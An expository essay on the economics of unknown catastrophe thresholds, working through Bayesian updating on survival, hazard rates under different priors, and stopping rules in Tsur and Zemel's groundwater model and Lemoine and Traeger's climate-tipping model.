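# Unknown catastrophe thresholds and learning by approaching them

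## What an unknown threshold is and what survival teaches

An unknown catastrophe threshold is the level of some quantity at which a disaster begins, when nobody knows that level beforehand. Groundwater pumping, pollution and global warming all pose this problem in some form. People gain by pushing the quantity further, the damage past the threshold is large and often permanent, and the most direct way to find the threshold is to cross it. Economists have studied such problems formally since the 1970s, mostly in relation to natural resources and the environment. The rising capability of AI systems is a newer and more disputable candidate for the same analysis.

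A person walking out on a frozen lake faces an unknown threshold. The ice thins with distance from the shore, and at some point it will no longer hold her. Once she is forty metres out, she knows that the first forty metres hold and she can walk around on them as long as she likes, but she doesn't know whether the forty-first will hold. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) uses a similar example of a skater on thin ice, but in that paper the ice first cracks and only later breaks. In the simplest models, it breaks as soon as the threshold is crossed.

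The standard worked case is a coastal aquifer, a body of fresh groundwater next to the sea. *Uncertainty and Irreversibility in Groundwater Resource Management* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994; journal version 1995) sets it out in full. Pumping removes water, and natural recharge puts water back, faster as the aquifer empties. The water table sinks when pumping exceeds recharge, rises when pumping falls short of it, and stays level when the two match. If the table sinks to some unknown depth, salt water enters, the aquifer becomes useless, and pumping stops for good.

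The same few terms apply to all of these cases. The *level* is the quantity that brings the disaster nearer as it rises. In the aquifer, it is the depth of the water table below its starting point, and x is the greatest depth reached so far. (Tsur and Zemel instead track the stock of water, which falls towards danger, so the direction is reversed in their formulas.) The *threshold*, X, is the depth at which the salt comes in. The pumper does not know X but has some view of where it may lie, perhaps from the geology. The *prior* is that view before any pumping, expressed as a probability distribution. F(x) is the probability that X is no greater than x, and the density f(x) measures how concentrated the probability is around each depth.

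*Survival* is the observation that the water is still fresh at depth x. If crossing the threshold has an immediately visible effect, survival means that every depth down to x is safe, and the water table can rise and fall within this *safe region* indefinitely without danger. A *step* is a move to a depth never reached before, and only a step carries risk. The economic papers also call a step an experiment, although its only possible results are that nothing happens or that the disaster occurs.

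### From cakes to aquifers

The economist Murray Kemp gave the problem its first formal treatment in 1976, when he asked how to eat a cake of unknown size. The cake stands for a resource such as an oil field or a seam of ore. The level is the amount eaten and the threshold is the size of the cake, so the eater learns the size only when the cake runs out. Kumar (2005), in *How to eat a cake of unknown size*, recounts the results. Someone who knows the size of the cake, and who cares somewhat less about the future than about the present, eats less and less over time. Kemp found that this need not be true of someone who does not know the size. Two years later Glenn Loury showed that the best rate of eating depends on the shape of the prior, and is constant if and only if the prior is exponential.

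Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, extended the problem to pollution. Her examples were radioactive waste, which is relatively harmless until it reaches a sufficiently high concentration, and the ozone layer, which the exhaust of supersonic aircraft was thought likely to erode. One of the paper's two models is Kemp's problem again, in which society mines a resource of fixed but unknown size. In the pollution model, the critical level is drawn at random at every moment, independently of earlier draws. Cropper calls this randomness "objective uncertainty", as distinct from ignorance. A lethal dose varies from one person to the next, and the amount of exhaust the stratosphere can take varies with conditions that no regulator controls. A year without catastrophe at some pollution level is therefore no evidence that the next year at that level will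 be safe. The catastrophe in this model is also reversible, since society recovers once pollution drops back below the critical value.

Tsur and Zemel added recharge to the resource problem. Without recharge, a resource only shrinks, like a cake being eaten, and anyone who wants to keep consuming it must keep advancing into the unknown. But an aquifer refills, so a pumper can draw water indefinitely at the rate of recharge without advancing any further. The pumper therefore has a choice about whether to stop, and where it is best to stop became the main question of their work.

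Researchers have also applied the approach to problems unrelated to water. Liski and Salanié trace it from Kemp through a 1991 model by Rob, in which the threshold is a kink in a demand curve, to recent papers in which several firms or countries share a threshold.

### Events that need a new level, and events that do not

The difference between Cropper's two models later got a name. Tsur and Zemel (1998), in *Resource exploitation under environmental uncertainty*, sorted catastrophic events into *endogenous* and *exogenous* ones. *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity and Ecological Events*, also by Tsur and Zemel, gives the fullest definition, with the collapse of a habitat as the disaster. An endogenous event depends only on what the managers of the resource do. The habitat collapses only when they push it past a fixed critical level, which they do not know. Something outside their control,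 such as a disease outbreak or bad weather, triggers an exogenous event. The state of the habitat still matters, because a depleted habitat withstands less, but a level of depletion that did no harm for decades can still end in collapse.

Suppose the managers hold the level constant for fifty years. If the event is endogenous, they are certain to be safe for all fifty years, provided they were safe on the first day. If it is exogenous, with a hazard of 1% a year at that level, their chance of avoiding it for fifty years is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, and they can eliminate the risk only by moving to a level with no hazard.

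Survival carries quite different information in the two cases. Where the event is endogenous, one day at level x is as informative as a century there, because the sole question is whether X lies above x, and the first day settles it. With an exogenous event and a known hazard, fifty safe years change nothing: the risk in year fifty-one is the same 1%. (If the managers did not know the hazard, a long quiet record would be evidence that it is low, and then the length of the record would count. The standard exogenous models take the hazard as given.)

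The importance of the distinction between exogenous and endogenous models is easy to miss because both have a hazard rate in their equations. Liski and Salanié point out that the two make opposite assumptions about the present. In the usual exogenous model, the disaster will eventually come and policy can only delay or soften it, whereas in the endogenous model, the managers have certainly avoided it so far.

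It can be hard to tell whether the uncertainty about a real disaster is endogenous or exogenous. Tsur and Zemel (2012), in *Dynamic and stochastic analysis of environmental and natural resources*, give the endogenous kind a better name, "ignorance uncertainty", and observe that a threshold that looks fixed becomes exogenous once the weather affects when it gives way. Many cases probably combine an unknown but roughly fixed limit with fluctuations around it. The larger the fluctuations, the less a safe record at a given level guarantees about staying at that level. Tsur and Zemel (2021), in *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats*, still classify catastrophes partly by the uncertain conditions that trigger them.

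The rest of the argument here concerns the endogenous kind, with a fixed threshold and a crossing that everyone sees immediately.

### The updating rule

Take any candidate value z for the threshold and ask how likely survival at x would be if z were the true value. If z is at or below x, the disaster would have happened already, so the chance of observing survival is 0. If z is above x, the chance is 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these numbers and rescales the result so that the total comes to 1 again. All the probability at or below x therefore disappears. What remains is the part above x, whose total was 1 − F(x), and dividing by that total gives the new density:

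f(z) / (1 − F(x)) for every z above x, and zero elsewhere.

Liski and Salanié call this "simple truncation of the prior", and updating in this family of models involves nothing more elaborate.

The first is that survival rules out only the depths already passed and doesn't change the relative odds of the rest. If the pumper originally thought a threshold near 30 metres twice as likely as one near 40, she should still think so after reaching 20 metres safely. Any further information about where the threshold lies has to come from another source, such as the geology or a near miss.

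The other is that rescaling can only push the remaining density up. Every depth not yet tried is now at least as likely to hold the threshold as it was at the outset. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, describe survival as "good news", since it tells the decision-maker that the threshold may still lie ahead, and it is good news in that sense. But the probability that used to sit on the levels behind has to go somewhere, and it goes onto the levels in front. (In their own model nobody sees the crossing. The density ahead still rises there, but by less, because some probability stays behind on thresholds already crossed whose damage has not yet arrived.)

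From the new density it is a short way to the risk of moving on. The chance that a move from x to some higher level b hits the threshold is the probability between the two, rescaled:

(F(b) − F(x)) / (1 − F(x)).

Shrink the move until b is only just above x, divide by the distance, and the result is the *hazard rate*:

λ(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x)).

This is the risk per unit of further advance, given that nothing has gone wrong so far. It is measured per metre of depth rather than per unit of time. Multiplying it by the speed at which the water table is sinking, as Tsur and Zemel do, gives the risk per year. If the table stands still, its speed is zero, so the risk is zero whatever the value of λ. The risk is also zero if the table rises or sinks back through depths it has already reached.

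The chance of getting from a to b without disaster, starting from a safe position at a, is

(1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(a)),

and it does not matter how many steps the move takes. Suppose that the pumper pauses at some depth m on the way. The first leg succeeds with probability (1 − F(m)) / (1 − F(a)) and the second with probability (1 − F(b)) / (1 − F(m)). Multiplied together, the two terms in m cancel. To put numbers on it, let the threshold be equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 10, and let the move be from 2 to 8. In one leap the chance of success is 2/8, or 25%. With a pause at 5 it is 5/8 × 2/5, which is 25% again. A thousand tiny steps would give the same figure.

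Approaching a danger gradually helps if warnings arrive before the disaster, or if the pause allows time for some other kind of study. In the bare model there are no warnings, and the pumper learns at m only that she has reached m, which she could have foreseen. Tsur and Zemel make the corresponding point that an optimal plan drawn up on the first day already allows for everything the owner of the resource will learn by surviving, so the owner has no reason to revise it unless the catastrophe occurs. A pumper who sensibly decided to go down to 30 metres has no new reason to stop at 20, or to carry on past 30, merely because all has gone well.

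### Three priors, one safe record

The shape of the prior determines whether the next step is riskier than the last. Three textbook shapes show the range. To make them comparable, each starts with a hazard rate of 0.1 per unit at level 0.

Under a *uniform* prior from 0 to 10, X is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, so F(x) = x/10 and λ(x) = 1/(10 − x). The hazard rises with every safe unit because the threshold is certain to lie in the range that remains, and that range keeps shrinking. If 9 proves safe, the threshold must lie between 9 and 10.

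With an *exponential* prior of mean 10, the survival term 1 − F(x) equals e^(−x/10), and λ(x) is 0.1 at every x. Truncating and rescaling this curve gives the same curve shifted to the right. Someone who has safely gone 8 units, or 80, therefore has the same probability distribution over the remaining distance to the threshold as someone just starting.

A *heavy-tailed* prior leaves substantial probability on very distant thresholds. A simple example is 1 − F(x) = 10/(10 + x), which gives a hazard of λ(x) = 1/(10 + x) that falls as the safe record grows. Such a prior suits someone who is unsure even of the threshold's scale and takes each safe unit as a sign that the scale is larger than she feared.

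| Prior | Risk of the next unit at x = 0 | at x = 5 | at x = 8 | Distance ahead within which the threshold lies with even odds, at x = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 10 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 unit |
| Exponential, mean 10 | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 6.9 units |
| Heavy-tailed | 9.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 18 units |

The three observers in this table start with nearly the same estimate of the risk from the next unit. After the same eight safe units, one observer's estimate is about ten times another's, even though all three have applied the updating rule correctly.

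The proportional rate at which λ grows with x is f′(x)/f(x) + λ(x), where f′ is the slope of the density f. The second term comes from the rescaling and is never negative, so survival on its own raises the hazard. The hazard falls only where the density declines fast enough to outweigh this effect. A uniform density does not decline, so its hazard rises. An exponential density declines at exactly the rate that cancels the effect, so its hazard stays constant. The heavy-tailed density above declines twice as fast as needed to cancel it, so its hazard falls.

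The right shape for the hazard depends on the subject matter and cannot be derived from the mathematics. Kumar, writing about minerals, argues for a rising hazard whenever the deposit has a known maximum size, and compares this to ageing or wear. He considers a constant hazard unrealistic for a finite stock, and a falling one even more so. This is persuasive for ore, though a maximum strictly requires only that the hazard increase without limit near the end; it could fall for a while first. The argument is weaker where nobody can name a level that the threshold cannot exceed. When the possible size has no upper bound, Kumar allows the hazard to rise or fall.

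### When there may be no threshold at all

So far we have assumed that a threshold exists, but people often disagree about that too. We can account for this by putting some prior probability on there being no threshold, so that F levels off below 1.

Suppose there is an even chance that no threshold exists, and that otherwise X is uniform on 0 to 10. Of 100 such aquifers, fifty have no threshold and the other fifty have thresholds spread evenly, five to each unit of depth. If all of them are pumped down to 8, forty turn salty and sixty stay fresh, including the fifty with no threshold. The owner of a surviving aquifer, who cannot tell which kind she has, should therefore raise her probability that there is no threshold from 50% to 50/60, or 83%.

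Pumping one more unit ruins five of the sixty, or 8.3%, whereas the first unit ruined five of a hundred, or 5%. So after eight safe units, the owner is right to be much more confident that her aquifer has no threshold, and the next unit is also considerably more dangerous than the first.

The two figures are consistent because they measure different things. The chance that any threshold lies ahead has dropped from 50% to 17%, which is also the risk of going all the way to 10. But the remaining risk is concentrated in two units of depth, whereas the original 50% was spread over ten. At 9, the chance of no threshold rises to 91%, and the risk of the next unit rises to 9.1%. The danger disappears only at 10, and it does so all at once. Someone who says that eight safe units show the thing is probably harmless is therefore right, and so is someone who says that each further unit is riskier than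 the last. Pointing to the safe record will not settle what they should do next.

This pattern does not always hold. Suppose the chance of no threshold is still 50%, but X otherwise follows the exponential prior with mean 10. As most people would expect, surviving eight units then raises the probability of no threshold to 69% and lowers the risk of the next unit from 4.8% to about 3%.

The record gives little evidence about which of these two priors is better. The chance of eight safe units was 60% under the first and 72% under the second, so an observer who began undecided between them should now lean towards the second by about 55 to 45.

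## When to stop advancing: Tsur and Zemel's groundwater model

Whether to take the next step depends on its risk, its benefit, and what crossing the threshold would destroy. Tsur and Zemel's groundwater model combines all three, but a much simpler problem illustrates the main idea.

### A toy version

Suppose that holding the level at x yields an income of x a year for ever, and that crossing the threshold cuts the income to nothing from then on. The decision-maker can move to any level at once and can stop wherever she likes. She has safely reached x and is thinking of moving up to y and staying there. The move brings in y a year if it succeeds, and it succeeds with probability (1 − F(y)) / (1 − F(x)). The bottom half of that fraction is the same whichever y she picks, so the best y is the one that maximises

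y · (1 − F(y)).

The same answer comes from looking at one small step. A step of size δ adds δ to her income and, with probability λ(x)·δ, destroys the whole income x. It is worth taking as long as

λ(x) · x < 1.

If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and b, the hazard rate is 1/(b − x) and the product reaches 1 at b/2, so she should stop halfway. Under an exponential prior, the hazard rate is one divided by the mean, so she should stop at the mean. Under the heavy-tailed prior used earlier, with 1 − F(x) = 10/(10 + x), the product is x/(10 + x), which never reaches 1, so she should never stop. As she advances, her average income rises towards 10 while her chance of having any income falls towards zero. This odd recommendation depends on income rising without limit.

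Patient and impatient people stop at the same level because the rule does not depend on the discount rate, ρ. An income of x a year forever is worth x/ρ today, so ρ divides both the potential gain and the potential loss, and cancels out.

Following the rule can mean taking a large risk. With a uniform prior from 0 to 10, someone who starts at 0 should go to 5, even though she has a 50% chance of hitting the threshold on the way, because she has no income to lose at 0. Someone who already holds a safe 4 should also go to 5, but she gains little on average, since her chance of success is five in six and her expected income is 4.17. Someone at 8 should stay there. Diekert (2015), in *Threatening Thresholds*, finds the same pattern for the use of a renewable resource: the more valuable the safe level, the less worthwhile it is to experiment beyond it.

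If she knew where the threshold was before setting off, she would go right up to it. She would then get 5 a year on average instead of 2.5, so a geological survey that located the threshold would double the value of the enterprise.

Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*, derived the same rule from a different problem. A company sends newsletters to a subscriber who tolerates a certain number a week and unsubscribes for good the first time the company exceeds it. The company knows how such limits vary among subscribers but not what hers is. Johari and Schmit prove that the company does best to choose one number at the outset and never change it, rather than start low and send more each week for as long as she stays. The best number maximises r(x)·(1 − F(x)), where r(x) is the reward from sending x newsletters, and does not depend on how heavily the company discounts the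 future.

Suppose the best plan were to send two newsletters this week and three next week, rather than three straight away. A subscriber whose limit is below two would leave under either plan. With any other subscriber, the company could keep sending two for ever, but it plans to switch to three. Switching must therefore be worth at least as much as staying at two for ever, so the company has no reason to wait a week before doing it.

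These results assume that the limit is fixed. Johari and Schmit also solve the case in which the subscriber's limit varies at random from week to week, much like the critical level in Cropper's pollution model. A constant number is still best, but it now depends on the discount rate. If the reward is x and the limit is uniform on 0 to 10, a company that values next week's income at 95% of this week's should choose about 1.8 instead of 5, and a more patient company should choose even less. The best number is lower because the company runs the risk of exceeding a varying limit every week instead of only once.

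### Why small steps teach nothing here

In the toy model, approaching an unknown danger in small steps does not improve the odds of survival, and nothing learned on the way can change where to stop, even though small steps seem prudent.

If a step triggers the disaster, the decision-maker learns roughly where the threshold was but has nothing left to decide. She therefore only needs to plan for the case where each step proves safe, and she can do that before setting out. Her plan is a list of levels with no branches, and she moves to the next one only if the disaster has not happened. Her total risk depends only on the highest level in the list, and she gains less while she waits at the lower ones, so she may as well go to the highest level directly. Diekert similarly finds that if it is worth raising the use of the resource at all, it is worth doing so only once.

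In Tsur and Zemel's model, the aquifer's owner lowers the water table gradually only because gradual pumping is the most profitable, not because she is probing for the threshold.

The result needs strong assumptions, and people who recommend small steps are often relying on one of them being false. If a warning came before disaster, the plan could change in response. It could also change if a crossing were sometimes survivable, as Johari and Schmit show with a version of their model in which the subscriber is forgiving. When the company exceeds her limit, she may merely ignore the newsletter, and the company can see that she did. Its best plan then changes with experience. The company searches for her limit by roughly halving the interval in which it could lie, and stops while still unsure, because locating the limit more exactly would not justify the risk of losing her. In their computations,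 the company starts above the best constant number if she usually forgives, and below it if she rarely does and the company is patient.

The loss must also be the same size no matter how far past the threshold one goes. Diekert finds that gradual experimentation can be best when the damage grows with the overshoot, because a small step limits the possible damage.

A company also has many subscribers, so it can apply what it learns from losing one to the others. A town that ruined its only aquifer would have no use for what it learned. Johari and Schmit simulated 2,000 subscribers, one after another, and compared several ways of learning how their limits vary. The most successful method pushed the first 110 subscribers to their limits, earning no reward from them, and then used one number for everyone else.

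### What lies past the danger

So far a crossing has only ended the income, but many disasters do further harm. Suppose that a crossing also costs D a year from then on. A step now puts x + D at risk, and the rule becomes

λ(x) · (x + D) < 1.

With a uniform prior from 0 to b, the stopping point moves down from b/2 to (b − D)/2. If D is as large as b, she should never set out.

The rule is less reliable when there may be no threshold. With the earlier prior (an even chance of no threshold, and X otherwise uniform on 0 to 10) and D = 10, the hazard rate up to level 10 is 1/(20 − x), and the product reaches 1 at x = 5. If she stops there, she has a 75% chance of earning 5 a year and a 25% chance of losing 10 a year, which averages to a gain of 1.25 a year.

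But under this prior the danger ends at 10. If she goes past 10 to some level y, she is equally likely to earn y or lose 10, for an average of y/2 − 5. That is better than 1.25 when y is above 12.5. So she should stop at 5 unless she can reach a level above 12.5, in which case she should go to the highest level she can reach. This is still true once she has reached 5 safely. She then has a two-thirds chance of getting through the rest, and going on is better than staying at 5 only if she can reach a level above 12.5.

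Two people can therefore agree on the prior, the record and the damage, and still disagree about whether to stop at 5, because one thinks 15 is attainable and the other thinks 12 is the ceiling. If 15 is attainable, the plan with the higher average ends in disaster half the time, so someone who cared about more than averages might reasonably refuse the gamble even then. They can't use the safe record to settle who is right, because it covers only the levels already reached, and claims about benefits far beyond those levels are hard to check.

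### The aquifer

In the aquifer, income depends on the level in a more complicated way. Let x again be the depth of the water table below its starting point in a full aquifer. R(x) is the yearly recharge at that depth, Y(g) the yearly benefit from using g units of water, and C(x) the cost of lifting one unit to the surface. Tsur and Zemel assume that a full aquifer has no recharge and that recharge grows with depth, though by less and less. The benefit of water also grows by less and less, and lifting costs do not fall as the table sinks. A pumper who takes out exactly the recharge earns

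w(x) = Y(R(x)) − C(x)·R(x)

a year for as long as she likes. Once the salt comes in, she earns nothing.

Even with no danger of salt, going ever deeper would not pay. To see where to stop, suppose that a pumper who has been holding the table at depth x takes out one unit more than the recharge, just once, and then holds the table at its new and slightly lower position. She gets the value of that unit. She also gets a little more recharge every year from then on, but she has to lift all her water slightly further. Put in terms of yearly income, with a discount rate of ρ, her net gain is

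L(x) = (ρ + R′(x)) · (Y′(R(x)) − C(x)) − C′(x)·R(x),

where the prime marks a rate of change. She should lower the table where L is positive and let it recover where L is negative. If L reaches zero before the aquifer is empty, it does so at one depth only, and that is where she should settle, wherever she began. Call this the risk-free depth.

A threshold at a known depth would change little. Tsur and Zemel (2002), in *Endangered aquifers*, show that if it lay above the risk-free depth, she would lower the table until it was just short of the threshold and keep it there. Since she would never trigger the disaster, it would make no difference to her plan how bad the disaster was. The size of the disaster matters only because she does not know where the threshold is. Each further unit of depth then carries an expected loss of

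M(x) = λ(x) · w(x),

the hazard rate times the yearly income that the salt would end. Going deeper is worthwhile only while L(x) is greater than M(x). The toy rule is a special case of this, in which each further unit of the level adds 1 to the yearly income, so L is always 1, and w(x) is simply x.

The risk of lowering the water table depends on the greatest depth it has ever reached as well as on its current depth, so a plan might in principle lower the table and let it rise again repeatedly. Tsur and Zemel prove that at least one optimal plan never changes direction. Suppose the pumper lowers the table to 30 metres and then lets it recover. The table passes 20 metres twice, at risk on the way down and safely on the way up. If lowering it from 20 metres was worthwhile when that was dangerous, it must be worthwhile now that it is safe, so she has no reason to let the table rise. Suppose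 instead that she lets the table rise and then lowers it again. She then makes opposite decisions at the same depth with the same knowledge, which makes sense only if she is indifferent between them. So from any starting point, she can do no better than to keep lowering the table, keep letting it rise, or hold it where it is.

### A range of places to stop

At the risk-free depth, L is zero while M is still positive, so the pumper should stop before she gets there, at the depth where L and M are equal. Tsur and Zemel's most distinctive result is that a pumper who is already anywhere between these two depths should stay where she is. If she starts shallower, she should lower the table only to the shallow edge of this *stopping range*, and if she starts deeper, she should let it recover only to the deep edge. Tsur and Zemel call the range an equilibrium interval, and it replaces the single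 best depth that the pumper would have with a known threshold or none.

The range exists because the level she has just reached is safe, but the level just beyond it might not be. If she moves back, she gives up L(x) per unit and gains no safety. If she moves on, she gains L(x) but faces an expected loss of M(x). Wherever L lies between zero and M, she loses by moving in either direction. A graph of her expected payoff against the level she moves to has a kink at the greatest depth reached so far, and the kink moves with her as she advances. In an ordinary problem the graph is smooth, and the best place to stay is the single point where the slope is zero. Here, it is best to stay at any depth where the graph rises to the kink and falls beyond it, and a whole range of depths can meet that condition.

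Tsur and Zemel calculate the size of the range in a worked example. They assume that recharge is proportional to depth, that each unit of water costs the same to lift from any depth, and that the benefit of water follows a quadratic curve. If depth is measured so that the risk-free depth is 1, and income so that the pumper earns 1 a year there, the steady income at depth x is 2x − x². Tsur and Zemel set the discount rate equal to the recharge rate (the yearly recharge per unit of depth) and the hazard rate to 2 per unit of depth. With these values, L(x) is 4(1 − x) and M(x) is 2(2x − x²).

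| Depth x | Steady income | Gain from going deeper, L | Expected loss from going deeper, M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 3 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.586 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Setting L equal to M gives x² − 4x + 2 = 0, and the relevant solution is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. A pumper who starts with a full aquifer should therefore plan to lower the water table by 0.586 instead of 1, and the stopping range covers the remaining 41% of the distance. At 0.75, for instance, she would lose 1 per unit by raising the water table, and lowering it further would gain her 1 per unit at an expected loss of 1.88 per unit.

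Stopping early costs the pumper relatively little, because at 59% of the depth she already has 83% of the income. With a hazard rate of 2, her chance of reaching 0.586 without hitting salt is e^(−1.17), or 31%, compared with 14% if she carries on to 1. Even the best plan therefore ruins the aquifer more often than not. As in the toy model, this is because a full aquifer yields no recharge, so the pumper has little to lose at first. Tsur and Zemel chose the hazard rate as an illustration, so these odds are not an estimate for a real aquifer.

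They also depend on the salt doing no harm beyond ending the income. If it also cost her 1 a year, the most the aquifer could earn in a year, she should stop at 0.268. If it cost her 2 a year, she should not lower the water table at all. This agrees with the more general point in Tsur and Zemel (2002) that a large enough penalty can rule out any lowering of the table, but the loss of the aquifer alone never does.

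Unlike in the toy model, the discount rate affects where the pumper stops. Lowering the table releases a one-time batch of water on top of the higher yearly recharge, and an impatient pumper values that batch more. She would stop at about 0.38 if her discount rate were close to zero, and at 0.81 if it were four times the recharge rate.

Because of the stopping range, two owners with identical aquifers and the same beliefs can both be right to keep their water tables at different levels. Suppose that, before anyone thought about salt, one lowered the table to 0.6 and the other to 0.9. Both should now stay where they are permanently. The first owner's refusal to go from 0.6 to 0.9 therefore doesn't imply that 0.9 is the wrong level for the second. Tsur and Zemel call this hysteresis in *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events*, a term economists also use for investments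 that nobody would make today but that are not worth undoing.

If the hazard rises and falls with depth, because some layers of rock are more likely than others to contain the threshold, L and M can be equal at several depths, and the water table may be able to settle at more than one of them. Where it settles then depends on where it started. Choosing between these depths can require comparing whole plans, as with the level of 12.5 in the toy example.

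In the model, the pumper slows down as she approaches the planned depth and never quite reaches it. Tsur and Zemel (2002) point out that if the threshold lies beyond that depth, she will never learn that her plan was safe. The rule also assumes that the water table stops sinking when she decides it should. A lag between her decision and the water table's response would reduce that control.

### When the risk of catastrophe speeds things up

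In Tsur and Zemel's model, the threat of disaster always makes the pumper hold back. Other threats can have the opposite effect: a mine owner who expects the government to seize the mine will dig faster. Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied a society that gains from polluting activities and faces a risk of irreversible environmental collapse that either rises with pollution or stays the same. Tsur and Zemel report that the threat in such a model can lead the society to exploit the environment more heavily than it would without the threat, to get as much as it can before the collapse.

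Tsur and Zemel trace the disagreement to the type of event and the form of the damage. Clarke and Reed's collapse is exogenous, meaning that it can come at any time, even if pollution stays constant. If the yearly chance of such an event is the same whatever anyone does, restraint doesn't reduce the risk, and the future is worth less because it may never come. In the aquifer, the pumper stops going deeper partly because lifting costs would be higher later, and those costs matter less to her if she may lose the aquifer anyway. Tsur and Zemel (2002) show that in this case she ends up with a lower water table than she would have without the risk.

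If an exogenous event costs a fixed amount to repair and becomes more likely as the aquifer empties, she should be more cautious than she would be without the threat. If the chance of the event is constant instead, the threat should not change the water level she settles at, however large the repair cost.

*Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, by De Zeeuw and Zemel, shows how the best policy depends on the kind of damage by comparing two events that can strike a polluted environment at random. A "doomsday" event ends all economic activity and leaves a value of zero. If its yearly hazard is constant, it has the same effect as a higher discount rate, and the best policy is to pollute more. The other event makes all pollution more harmful from then on, and the threat of it always calls for less pollution. If its hazard rises steeply enough with pollution, society should keep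 pollution even lower than it would after the event, because cutting pollution reduces the chance of the event as well as the harm from the pollution itself.

The difference arises because doomsday destroys the value of carrying on, and pollution lowers that value. A more polluted society therefore has less to lose. With enough pollution, carrying on could be worth less than nothing, and doomsday would then be an improvement in the model. De Zeeuw and Zemel reasonably advise care in basing policy on such models. Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2011), in *Optimal management with potential regime shifts*, likewise find that the effect of a threat is ambiguous in only one of their four cases, where the stock collapses and the manager's actions affect the probability of collapse.

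None of this creates a reason to hurry when the threshold is fixed and everyone sees a crossing at once. A pumper who holds the water table still then runs no risk, so she adds no hazard to her discount rate, and the stopping range never extends below the risk-free depth. But the range also depends on that safety. If an event can strike at any level, there is no boundary between safe and unknown levels, so the kink disappears and Tsur and Zemel find isolated resting points instead of a range. Anyone using their model to argue for holding the water table still would first have to show that doing so is safe.

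## How Lemoine and Traeger put an unknown threshold into a climate model

In Tsur and Zemel's aquifer, the pumper has nothing left to decide once the salt comes in, but people who cross a climate threshold would still have to choose how much carbon dioxide (CO2) to emit. Lemoine and Traeger (2012) include these later choices in their model in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*. Warming past an unknown level permanently changes how the climate behaves in the model. The loss depends on how much CO2 is in the air when the change comes and on how people respond, rather than being a fixed amount.

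Lemoine and Traeger started with DICE, the economist William Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate, which the US government has used to estimate the harm from emissions. In DICE, economic output produces CO2, which builds up and warms the planet, and warming reduces output. Each year a single policymaker divides output between consumption, investment and cutting emissions. The optimal carbon tax equals the harm that one more tonne of CO2 does under the best policy.

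Lemoine and Traeger added a tipping point, an abrupt and irreversible change in the climate, and compared two kinds in separate runs. A *feedback* tipping point amplifies warming, for instance because thawing permafrost releases methane. Once it is crossed, doubling the CO2 in the air eventually warms the planet by 4, 5 or 6°C instead of DICE's 3°C. A *carbon sink* tipping point reduces the flow of CO2 from the atmosphere into oceans, soils and forests by 25, 50 or 75%. The policymaker knows exactly what the tipping point would do, but not the temperature that triggers it.

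These disasters are milder than the loss of an aquifer, because even the strongest feedback would leave most of the economy intact. In DICE's damage formula, 3°C of warming reduces world output by about 2.5%, and 6°C reduces it by about 9%.

### Before and after tipping

The model has two value functions. V₁ is the value of following the best policy once the climate has tipped, and V₀ is the value of following it beforehand. Both depend on the current state S, which consists of the capital stock, the CO2 in the air, the temperature and the date. Let u be this year's welfare, β the factor that discounts next year's value, and S′ next year's state. Leaving out the small random swings in temperature that the model also contains, the two functions are

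V₁(S) = max [u + β·V₁(S′)]

V₀(S) = max [u + β·((1 − h)·V₀(S′) + h·V₁(S′))],

where "max" means that the policymaker picks the best available policy, and h is the chance of crossing the threshold during the year. After tipping there is no threshold left to worry about, so Lemoine and Traeger solve for V₁ first and then use it to find V₀. The loss from crossing is V₀ − V₁. In the aquifer, V₁ would be zero.

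The loss from a feedback tipping point grows as CO2 accumulates. If the climate tips early, the policymaker can avoid much of the extra warming by cutting emissions sharply, but if it tips late, even drastic cuts can't quickly remove the CO2 already in the air. Weakened carbon sinks do more of their damage early, because oceans and land may release CO2 for a while whatever the policymaker does. The threat of a stronger feedback therefore raises the carbon tax by the largest percentage shortly after 2100, and the threat of weaker sinks does so shortly after 2050.

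The chance h follows from the updating rule for a uniform prior. Let x be the highest warming so far, measured from 1900, and y the warming planned for next year. In their main runs, Lemoine and Traeger assume that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between x and 4.27°C. For any y between those two values,

h = (y − x) / (4.27 − x).

The risk of tipping is the planned warming divided by the unexplored range. If y is no higher than x, the risk is zero. The model starts in 2005 with x at 0.73°C, where a further 0.1°C carries a risk of 0.1/3.54, or 2.8%. If the world gets to 2.5°C without tipping, the unexplored range halves, and a further 0.1°C carries a risk of 5.6%.

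### What one more tonne costs

Suppose that one more tonne of CO2 this year lowers V₀ by c₀ and V₁ by c₁, and raises h by k. Its expected cost to the future is then

c₀ + h·(c₁ − c₀) + k·(V₀ − V₁).

If there were no tipping point, only c₀ would remain. Lemoine and Traeger call h·(c₁ − c₀) the *differential welfare impact*. It arises because the tonne may do more or less harm if the climate tips. The last term, k·(V₀ − V₁), is the *marginal hazard effect*. It arises because the tonne makes tipping more likely, and tipping destroys V₀ − V₁. In the aquifer, the expected loss M(x) from going deeper has the same form, a hazard rate multiplied by what a crossing would destroy.

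The marginal hazard effect is much larger than the differential welfare impact. Suppose that the world is warming by 0.02°C a year from 0.73°C, so that h is about 0.6%. Let V₀ be 100 and V₁ be 95, and consider a batch of emissions that warms next year by 0.001°C and lowers welfare by 0.010 before tipping or 0.018 after it. The differential welfare impact is 0.6% of the difference between those two reductions, or about 0.00005. The batch also raises h by about 0.03 percentage points. Multiplying that increase by the whole loss of 5 from tipping gives a marginal hazard effect of about 0.0014, which is about thirty times as large. The values and welfare reductions are invented, but the marginal hazard effect is much larger whenever the yearly hazard is low. In Lemoine and Traeger's breakdown of the carbon tax, the differential welfare impact is too small to plot.

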